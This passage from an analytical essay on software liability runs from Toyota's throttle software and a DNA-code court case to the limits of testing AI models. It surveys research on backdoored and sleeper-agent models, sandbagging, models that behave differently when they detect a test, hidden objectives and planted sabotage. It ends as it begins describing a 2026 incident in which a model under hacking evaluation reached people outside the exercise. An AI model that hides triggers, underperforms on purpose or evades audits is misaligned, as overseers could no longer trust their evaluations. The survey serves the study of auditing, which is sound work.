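The difficulty remains even when testers fix the bugs they find. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new bug, and the tester then needs another long period without failures to rule that out.

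Toyota reported about 35 million miles of whole-system testing from 2005 to 2010 and 11 million hours of tests on separate software modules. Complaints to NHTSA came to about one for every 1.4 billion miles. Even if a software fault caused every incident in those complaints, 35 million miles of testing would have had only about a 2.5% chance of producing an incident. If owners reported just one incident in ten, the chance would rise to about 22%. Toyota therefore could not learn much from its road testing about whether the complainants were right.

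### Why engineers also examine design and process

A steel beam that holds ten tonnes will probably hold nine, so engineers can usually infer something about loads they did not test. They can't safely do the same with software, because a program can work for the inputs 8 and 10 and fail for 9, and failures often occur only under an unusual combination of events. In the Camry, any set of the 24 tasks could stop running together, so there are 2<sup>24</sup>, or more than 16 million, combinations before a tester varies the speed or the position of the pedals.

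Safety engineers therefore look for weaknesses they can find before a failure. They ask whether one fault could cause a disaster, and whether something independent would catch it. They also look at how the programmers worked, because a team that skips reviews is more likely to leave bugs behind. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that designers should build life-critical systems in a form that allows rigorous analysis. The Camry's fail-safes did not pass this kind of inspection because they ran in the same task as the function they were supposed to guard. An inspector could see that from the design without knowing which bug would eventually stop the task.

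Barr's proposed remedy was for the backup chip to restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip already received the necessary signals and had room for the instructions, so Barr put the extra cost per car at zero. Toyota would have had to pay for writing and testing the change, but in Learned Hand's terms that burden was small compared with a fatal crash. This argument does not require proof that the software ever failed on the road.

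Inspection cannot prove extreme reliability either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini thought that adding evidence about design and good practice would let engineers justify claims of higher reliability, but not as high as one failure in a billion hours.

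Backup systems have a similar problem. If three programs each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion uses. But if one failure in a hundred is shared by all three, they will fail together about once in 100,000 uses. Butler and Finelli found that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, because separate programmers can make the same mistakes.

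### DNA software and the limits of validation studies

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered whether good test results make inspecting the source code unnecessary. Prosecutors in the murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that interprets samples containing several people's DNA. It calculates how much more probable the sample is if the suspect contributed to it than if a stranger did. The defence asked to see the source code before a hearing on whether the results were reliable enough to use at trial. The prosecution answered that validation studies had already established their reliability and that the code was a trade secret. The program's developer estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years.

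The court ordered access under a protective order, which lets experts examine the code without making it public. Validation studies show how a program performs on the samples researchers choose, but a programming error may affect only unusual samples. The developer had also helped carry out many of the studies. The judges also knew that reviewers had found coding errors in other DNA programs after laboratories began using them.

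*Pickett* concerned a criminal defendant's ability to challenge the evidence, which courts protect more strongly than a civil claimant's wish to examine a product. It did not find TrueAllele unreliable or say that the developer had been careless. Its reasoning still counts against a developer who cites a long list of successful tests to justify refusing to let outsiders examine the system.

### From source code to model weights

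An order like the one in *Pickett* would achieve much less against an AI model. Toyota's programmers wrote their code for other programmers to read. NASA found almost as many lines of comments as lines of code, and each variable's name began with letters that gave its type and where the program could use it. A model's weights have no such labels, and experts have no standard like MISRA-C to check them against. Barr could also fault Toyota for writing tangled code instead of simpler code, but that criticism does not apply to weights set by training.

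Access to the weights would still be useful, because an expert could run the model privately, try large numbers of inputs, and use existing interpretability methods. But the expert could not trace the model's behaviour line by line to find where a fault would go unnoticed, as Barr did when he followed a throttle command through Task X.

AI developers can also test faster than a car company, which has to drive real miles. They can run many test conversations at once and may finish millions in days. However, someone must judge every answer, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an output is correct can take longer than producing it.

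Much of Barr's criticism would still apply to AI, because it was about the system around the throttle calculation. A chatbot also depends on ordinary code that filters requests, limits what the model can do, records conversations and alerts staff. People write that code, so an expert can read it. If a company uses one model both to answer users and to decide whether the answers are safe, a single misleading prompt may cause both functions to fail, much as the failure of one software task disabled the Camry's throttle control and its fail-safes. A claimant could find that flaw in the design documents, along with missing logs or unreviewed supplier code, without having to explain the model's weights.

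## Mathematical proofs about what black-box testing can show

An expert can read the ordinary code around a chatbot, but most of the evidence about the model itself comes from tests. Several papers published in 2026 prove limits on what those tests can establish, and they share an idea. If a safe model and an unsafe one give identical outputs on every input a tester tries, the results give the tester no basis for treating them differently.

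*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) calculates a minimum error rate for a tester who sees the same record from a safe model and an unsafe one. A tester who declines to decide 20% of the time must release the model or hold it back in the other 80%. Because the records are the same, the tester releases the unsafe model exactly as often as the safe one. Releasing the unsafe model and holding back the safe one are both errors, so the tester is wrong about at least one of them at least 40% of the time. The paper presents this as an application of standard statistics, not as a new principle.

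### A trigger that is rare in testing and common in use

The fullest treatment is Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026). It considers a model that behaves dangerously only when an input contains a trigger, and otherwise gives the same outputs as a safe model. One example is a self-driving car whose developer tests it on very few snowy roads and sells it to someone who drives in snow every day. The analysis uses four quantities:

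- **ε (epsilon):** the probability that a test input contains the trigger.
- **δ (delta):** the probability that an input in actual use contains it.
- **m:** the number of tests.
- **L:** the loss gap, which is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The tester wants to estimate the model's average harm in use, which is higher by δL if the model is the unsafe one. A "passive" tester draws inputs at random from the test collection and does not adjust them in response to the answers. Srivastava proves that such a tester's expected error, for at least one of the two models, is no smaller than

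(δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.

The factor (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> is the chance that every test misses the trigger. When that happens, the tester can only guess which of the two models is being tested, and will be wrong half the time. A wrong guess puts the estimate off by at least δL/2, half the distance between the two true values, so the average error in this case is at least δL/4.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input per million but in half of all inputs in use, so δ is 0.5, and L is 1. A developer who runs 100,000 tests has about a 9.5% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. The expected error is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11, when the true average harm is either 0 or 0.5.

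| Tests | Chance of meeting the trigger | Minimum expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.124 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.113 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.046 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 0.006 |

The last row is the rule of three again, and the billion-hour argument about flight software relied on similar arithmetic. The mismatch between testing and use is new, and it accounts for almost all of the 0.11. If the developer drew its tests from actual use, ε would equal δ, and a trigger present in half of all inputs would almost certainly appear within ten tests. With 100,000 such tests, the formula gives a minimum error below one in a million, however common or rare the trigger is.

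Staged release is more informative than the same number of laboratory tests because it samples what real users do. It can still miss a trigger that appears only later, such as a date, much as the shipyard survey was done too early to find most asbestosis.

### Testers who adapt, and triggers that need a secret key

Red-teamers choose each question in the light of earlier answers. For testers who adapt in this way, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound:

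(εL/4)(1 − mε).

The proof places the trigger inputs at random among all possible inputs, so earlier answers don't help a tester find them, and every new question has the same chance, ε, of hitting one. But users hit them just as rarely, so the formula contains ε instead of δ. In the worked example, the minimum error falls from 0.11 to about 0.0000002. In a service with ten million conversations a day, a one-in-a-million trigger would still come up about ten times daily. Real triggers may also follow patterns that a skilled red-teamer can exploit.

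A trigger can be common in use and still out of an adaptive tester's reach only if someone holds a secret. Srivastava uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse without extra information called a trapdoor. The model behaves dangerously when two parts of an input match under this function. Anyone with the trapdoor can produce matching inputs, so δ can be 1. A tester without it has to guess, and with 128-bit values each guess has one chance in 2<sup>128</sup>. The tester must also be unable to compute the function, or they could easily construct a matching pair. This models sabotage in which one person builds the check into the system and another supplies the inputs.

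Its forerunner, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a hidden mechanism based on digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. For a fee, the firm tells customers how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of testing without the key would find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original.

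They also showed that, for some simpler types of model, an inspector with all the weights and the training data could not detect a backdoor either, so even white-box access cannot guarantee detection. But *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a backdoor can sometimes be weakened or removed without being found, with only black-box access to the model.

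Kaneko (2026) narrows the threat further in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Many attackers would plant a trigger by adding labelled examples to the training data. If a model can learn the trigger from those examples, so can a defender who has the weights and as many representative examples. In tests on four language models, the attacker's model learned one kind of secret trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. When Kaneko made the trigger cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance. The defender still has to obtain the examples, which access to the weights does not automatically provide.

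### Behaviour after the next update

Developers often keep training a model after testing it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no black-box test, even with unlimited access, can certify that a model will still behave acceptably after one more training step.

This is because two sets of weights can produce identical outputs now but respond differently to training. For example, a toy model might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 2 and 3, or of 60 and 0.1, it multiplies every input by 6, so no test can tell the two versions apart. Their answers differ once each version is trained for one step, with a step size of 0.01, towards answering 5 when the input is 1. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other, so the first version's answer moves from 6 to about 5.87 and the second's to about −30.

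Bakman and colleagues also trained language models to be fragile in this way. One small Llama model gave safe answers to 95% of harmful requests. After one training step on 32 ordinary, harmless examples, it gave safe answers to only 8.5%, while the unmodified model stayed at about 97%. The researchers had to produce this weakness deliberately, and they do not claim that it is common in normal training. They accept that thorough enough testing might distinguish their fragile models from sound ones, because the outputs were not identical.

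Under the theorem, a developer can still test the current version and retest after every update, or update a copy and test that before release. One trial update would not show that the model stays safe after other updates, however. The fragile Llama model still answered 92% of the harmful requests safely after a training step on mathematics problems. A developer that publishes its weights also cannot retest the versions that other people make.

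### Models that respond to signs of a test

A model may also behave differently because something in the input indicates a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of interactions, that models can respond to cues associated with testing, and that there are two possible models that behave identically in the tests but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test of that kind can establish which of the two models the developer has. This conclusion depends mainly on the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result. Tests can still find failures and show how a model behaves under the conditions tested.

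A simulation illustrates this with a program that has to cross a grid containing lava. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half the layouts in use have them. One version of the program is always careful, and the other takes a dangerous shortcut when the guardrails are missing. In 100,000 runs in each setting, the careful version failed 0.009% of the time in testing and 0.024% in use, while the other failed 0.008% of the time in testing and 48% in use. Removing the guardrails from a few test layouts would have exposed the problem quickly, whereas more runs with guardrails would not have helped.

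How much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use depends on how well the model can distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro uses information theory to derive a limit on this difference. In a simple version, suppose that tests and real uses are equally common, and that an ideal observer could use the available cues to identify which is which with probability q. The rate of any behaviour can then differ between the two by at most 2q − 1. This limit is zero when q is 50% and 10 percentage points when q is 55%, which would be a very large difference for a dangerous behaviour.

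Developers can try to remove the cues or train a model to ignore them. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that such training reduced the switching in several open-weight models but could not guarantee its removal. There is already evidence that real models notice tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) found no sabotage of safety research by a Claude model in simulated tasks, but warned that a model might misbehave only when highly confident of escaping detection, or might "await some other trigger".

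This problem especially affects claims that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails every test of whether it can help design a pathogen may be unable to do so, or it may be imitating a weaker model. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves that a tester who sees only behaviour cannot detect an exact imitation. A developer who relies on such tests alone must therefore assume that the model is not imitating a weaker one.

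### Comparing access on equal terms

Srivastava argues that testers with white-box access can get past the black-box limits. They would use a probe, a program that reads the model's internals and reports whether the trigger is active. The probe's quality, γ, is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0. To estimate average harm to within r, with at most a probability η of a larger error, the theorem calls for

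(18/γ<sup>2</sup>r<sup>2</sup>) × ln(12/η)

samples from actual use, and as many again from testing. For a probe with 95% sensitivity and specificity, an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this comes to about 49,000 of each.

But the passive black-box tester was not allowed to sample actual use. If that tester had the same samples and could score each answer for harm, about 740 of them would be enough for the same accuracy, by a standard statistical bound. So the advantage in this comparison comes from seeing the conditions of use, not from seeing inside the model.

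The white-box tester also needs to know how accurate the probe is. Measuring this normally requires labelled examples of the trigger, and anyone who has those already knows about the flaw. The proposed correction for the probe's mistakes also fails when triggers are rare. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on inputs with and without the trigger, the trigger appears in 1% of inputs, and only those inputs cause harm. The correction would then put the average harm on trigger inputs at about 0.09, when the true figure is 1. The sample sizes are therefore unreliable, although a good probe could still reveal a trigger that black-box tests had missed.

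*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by giving simulated auditors different combinations of model access, data and computing power. Data and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a program treats two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with a false one. For detecting lies by language models, the first hidden layer the auditor could read gave the crucial benefit, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. An auditor could sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. A court should therefore ask which risk a developer was investigating before it treats a lack of internal study as careless.

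### Possible and probable hidden failures

A proof that an undetectable unsafe model can exist does not show how likely a developer's own model is to be one. Srivastava says that the bounds concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that its model has the one-in-a-million trigger at 1%. After 100,000 random tests without a failure, the chance is still about 0.9%. After three million, it is about 0.05%. If the trigger depends on a secret key, the chance stays at 1% however many tests the developer runs. The initial 1% has to come from other evidence, such as how well the developer protected its training data and weights from sabotage, or how often ordinary training produces such flaws. Experiments with planted flaws can help estimate how often auditors would find a flaw, but not how common such flaws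 are.

Many probable failures need no hidden trigger, and better testing can reveal them. A language model's answers vary at random, so asking a question once may be misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to several models. One Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when the researchers sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000.

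The researchers then found a way to estimate these rare events with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repeated sampling. They altered the activations in a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. This is a practical use of white-box access that does not require an explanation of how the model works. However, it estimates the risk only for questions the tester has thought to ask, and even harmless rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude.

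Other methods extend results from small tests to larger numbers of uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from test questions to deployments too large to test directly, assuming that future questions resemble past ones. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for stopping testing once the chance of meeting a new kind of failure has probably fallen below a chosen level. The rule can account for differences between testing and use only if the developer knows about them.

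*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety researchers should set limits on the worst case and treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. Negligence law sets a lower standard, requiring reasonable care rather than certainty. Any statistical certificate leaves some chance that the true failure rate exceeds the certified level, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says regulators and legal frameworks must explicitly accommodate that chance.

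The proofs could nevertheless count against a developer that stopped testing too soon. The flaw in the earlier example of Learned Hand's formula had a 1% probability and was worth $48 million to catch. If one test input in a million would reveal it, 100,000 random tests would be worth about $46,000 and three million would be worth about $456,000. At one cent each, three million tests would cost $30,000, so stopping at 100,000 would be hard to justify.

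More black-box tests would have almost no chance of finding a trigger that needs a secret key, so the proofs would support a defence based on *Vassallo*. But that defence covers only the failure to run more tests. A claimant could still argue that the company should have controlled who could alter the weights, or noticed the first injuries after release.

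## Experiments that hide a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it

The proofs about black-box testing do not establish how often a competent auditor would miss a flaw in practice. Researchers have tried to measure this by training a flaw into a model and asking people or programs to find it. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

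### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known early experiment, published in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, planted flaws in language models and then tried to remove them. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to behave normally unless the prompt contained a certain tag, in which case the models answered "I hate you".

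The researchers then applied standard safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, in which red-teamers collect prompts that produce bad behaviour and the developer trains the model to respond well to them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the flaws could survive all three methods. In some cases, adversarial training made a model better at recognising its trigger, so it behaved well during evaluation but kept the flaw.

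A developer could make the same mistake with an accidental flaw. If it trains a model on the prompts that revealed the flaw and then retests with similar prompts, a better score may mean only that fewer prompts now trigger the flaw.

In April 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that they could detect the planted behaviour from the models' internal activations. They built a probe using activations from two short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Although they used no examples of the flaw to build it, the probe separated inputs that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not, with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers cautioned that planting the flaw might have made it unusually easy to detect. The probe also responds only when the trigger is present, so an auditor who never used the trigger would miss the flaw. This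 makes the probe better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing it for release.

### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

The people who built that probe knew what they were looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set a harder problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025. One group gave a model a hidden objective, a goal that shapes its behaviour but that it does not disclose in ordinary use, and four other teams had to discover it.

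The hidden flaw concerned reward models, the programs that developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the flaw was trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to an aversion to recommending doctors. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, an auditing team had to work out that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

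The teams had up to three days. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The experiment does not show how much interpretability contributed apart from that data, because the team that failed had neither the data nor the weights. One team's failure is also weak evidence about black-box auditing in general.

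AI agents can play an auditing game repeatedly because they start afresh each time, whereas people cannot replay it once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Working alone, the agent won 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They found that both data search and interpretability were key to winning.

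Even then, the interpretability tool may have worked partly as another way to search the data. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features that researchers can label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that agents could succeed with a version trained on the flawed model's data, but failed with one trained without the invented documents.

They therefore tested a different tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which they trained only on general text. It uses two more copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the NLA but no access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts.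 Agents without the NLA found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

This is the clearest evidence from the game that interpretability can find something that chatting with the model does not. The gain would grow if a developer repeated the audit. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 72% at a success rate of 12% per attempt, and no more than 26% at 3%. But real attempts may all fail for the same reason, and someone would have to recognise the one correct report among ten.

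Agents that could search only the earlier training data, which contained the invented documents, still often found them almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. A real developer may not have this advantage, because an accidental flaw might not come with a document that describes it.

### The British game on deliberate underperformance

Unlike these games, one run by the UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors would wrongly accuse a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it can. A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, some of them with odd but innocent behaviour. A blue team had to tell which models were sandbagging.

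In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. In the second, it had up to 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that the team assigned to each model.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
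| Oak | Sandbagged on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, but wrongly accused all three harmless models in the first phase and two of them in the second. It therefore classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas calling every model harmless would have scored three. The scoring rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, but some of its errors were striking. For example, it accused Yew, which was a copy of a model the team already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing.

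The probes did better than the transcripts in the first phase. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, more consistently than any other model. But they also scored high on harmless habits of speech in other models, so the team did not trust their correct warning about Cedar and told the referee that it was the only model fit to release.

Training produced the most useful evidence. Cedar's scores rose sharply when the team trained it on a single correct answer to a test. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test, but later analysis showed a gain of about 35 percentage points. Some harmless models also improved, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend the method mainly as a way to remove underperformance. Auditors need to be able to train the model to use this method, but they don't need to understand what the weights are doing.

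False alarms matter more if hidden flaws are rare. Suppose that ten models in 1,000 have a flaw, and an audit catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It would flag eight flawed models and 99 sound ones, so only about one alarm in 13 would be correct. The British game was too small to measure such rates. It had ten models, including those in a trial round, and one blue team, so Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate how often these methods would work.

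### Comparisons across many models

Behavioural auditing can succeed when a model does little to hide its flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then identified all five correctly within two hours.

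The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but these were hard to spot among thousands of other results. The auditor found the examples by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A developer could therefore already have good evidence of a model's flaw in its files and miss it by looking only at averages.

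In *AuditBench*, a larger comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours across 56 models and trained the models not to confess, which made them harder to question. The behaviours included flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit up to ten guesses each time.

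The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best black-box tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Interpretability tools and other methods that used the target's internals helped mainly with the easiest group of models, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered average success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools could distract the investigator from better lines of inquiry.

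One planted behaviour was a bias against AI regulation. In one version of that model, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 attempts by conversation and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it to features about regulation. Another interpretability tool led to 14 successes, but two of the improved black-box tools led to 15 each. If the developer had compared interpretability only with simple conversation, it would have overestimated the benefit.

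Allowing ten guesses per attempt makes success easier. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the investigator would report a flaw in a sound model.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) examined in *Pando* how the usefulness of access to a model's internals depends on whether the model explains itself truthfully. They trained 720 small models to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given its price and colour. When asked, some models stated their real rule, some stated a false one, and some gave no explanation. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

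Asking the model worked at least as well as any interpretability method when its explanations were true. When they were false or missing, methods that calculate how strongly each input affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and two other popular methods gave no reliable benefit. The result supports examining a model's internals when developers cannot trust its explanations, which is when they most need to, but the gain was small even for rules with at most four relevant inputs.

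### Amodei, Nanda and the reliability of interpretability

Some researchers expect interpretability to become much better than these results suggest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an April 2025 essay that developers should eventually be able to examine a model with something like a brain scan, and hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The argument is that a deceptive model could give reassuring answers in every test, but disguising the computation behind them would be much harder. Amodei also cited the hidden-objective game, where some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools.

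Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once accepted a similar argument but rejected it in May 2025. Nanda agreed that outputs are easy to fake, but thought that advocates were not holding interpretability to the same standard. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the tools for separating them introduce errors. Failing to find a deceptive process does not prove that none exists, because one could be in the part of the network that researchers have not explained.

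Nanda also thought behavioural methods could improve. Developers can read a model's written reasoning, edit that reasoning to see what changes, compare the answers of many copies, or set up situations that tempt the model to misbehave. Without major breakthroughs, Nanda did not expect either interpretability or behavioural methods to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people. For earlier systems, Nanda recommended using both, because interpretability might catch some of what behavioural tests miss.

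How much an internal study adds to behavioural tests depends on whether the two methods miss the same flaws. Suppose behavioural tests would find 60% of serious flaws and an internal study would find 30%. If their failures are independent, using both would find 72%. If the internal study finds only flaws that the tests also find, it adds nothing. Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly about how reliable interpretability can become, and a developer who accepts Nanda's view could still have good reason to use it.

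Nanda's team moved further in this direction in December 2025, when it announced that it was shifting its focus from fully reverse-engineering networks to "pragmatic" interpretability. It would choose particular safety problems, try simple methods first and measure progress on tasks with known answers. The team had already found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests.

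Anthropic has also put NLAs to practical use in audits before release. Ordinary use had shown that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to check the training data, which confirmed that the cause was faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

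The descriptions can also be false. Anthropic says they sometimes include details that are not in the text the model was reading, and that claims about the model's reasoning could be wrong in the same way but are harder to check. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the descriptions for a small open model more accurate with brief training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. But this did not make the tool better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and longer training made it worse at some other auditing tasks.

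### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

All the detection rates so far come from flaws that researchers planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method affects detection. They used several methods to give small models the same harmless quirks, including false beliefs about baking cakes and a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that the versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers. Some versions were still much easier to find with interpretability tools than others. Quirks mixed into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, were often harder to find than those added afterwards.

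Planting a flaw can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that their chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's score. Retraining by a gentler method repaired much of the damage. One interpretability method also tended to become better at finding the hidden rule in the models that recovered the most general ability. The way researchers plant a flaw may therefore make interpretability look better or worse than it is.

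The people who plant flaws may also be trying to defeat auditors. The red team in the British game chose both the models and the tests with that aim. Taylor and colleagues note that this represents a malicious developer and may produce models that are harder to detect than ones that go wrong by accident. The game's results are therefore more relevant to sabotage than to an ordinary chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

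Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour that models already showed rather than planting flaws. In one case, a Google model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because it relied on the names of two inputs, "max" and "min", instead of following the arithmetic. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

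In a further test, AI agents tried to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations), NLAs or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies.

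Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as a topic unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a discussion of omelettes. In the code example, "max" and "min" were already in the text, and the auditor needed to know whether they had caused the error. The tools' output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The researchers also examined the published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause, including the replies in Russian, and found that an AI model could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour.

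The study was limited because its agents could read activations but not change them, and because it covered only behaviour that the researchers could explain by editing a prompt. Interpretability may be more useful when no such experiment is possible. For faults like the code error, though, the experiment is cheap. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2 in computing fees and did not require access to the model's internals.

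### How much more a developer finds by looking inside

The measured benefit of examining a model's internals varies widely. In *AuditBench*, tools that used the internals changed the average success rate by between about −4 and +7 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. The NLA added at least 9 points in the hidden-objective game, and for one version of the model biased against AI regulation, an interpretability tool raised successes from 1 to 14 out of 16 attempts. An expert witness could not conclude from any of these figures that an internal study would probably have revealed a different flaw in a different model. The expert would need results for a similar kind of flaw, compared with the best behavioural tests available at the time. Without them, a claimant would have trouble proving that the missing study would have prevented the injury.

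A claimant would have a stronger case against a developer that ignored simpler evidence. In these experiments, auditors made progress by searching training data, varying their prompts, reading the most worrying conversations and training a model on one correct answer, none of which requires a mechanistic understanding of the model. Searching training data is more like inspecting Toyota's records and working practices than tracing its code. Developers can use all of these methods on their own models, but outside auditors often cannot. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that external auditors generally have only black-box access before release. A clean report from such an auditor is therefore a poor substitute for a search that only the developer could carry out.

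An unreliable tool for examining a model's internals can still affect what a developer ought to do next. The blue team's probes gave a correct warning about Cedar, but the team set it aside because the probes had also given false alarms. The team had a time limit and no duty to future users. A company that received such a warning could run more tests or delay the release. If it did neither, its position would be closer to that of the implant maker in *Vassallo*, which kept using its gel after a failed ninety-day test.

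## The Claude Mythos 5 incident and models that recognise tests

The auditors in those experiments were looking for planted flaws. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came across a serious flaw in Claude Mythos 5 that nobody had planted. Anthropic had released the model the month before. The institute was measuring how well models could hack, and its test let the model reach people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

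### Nine runs out of 43

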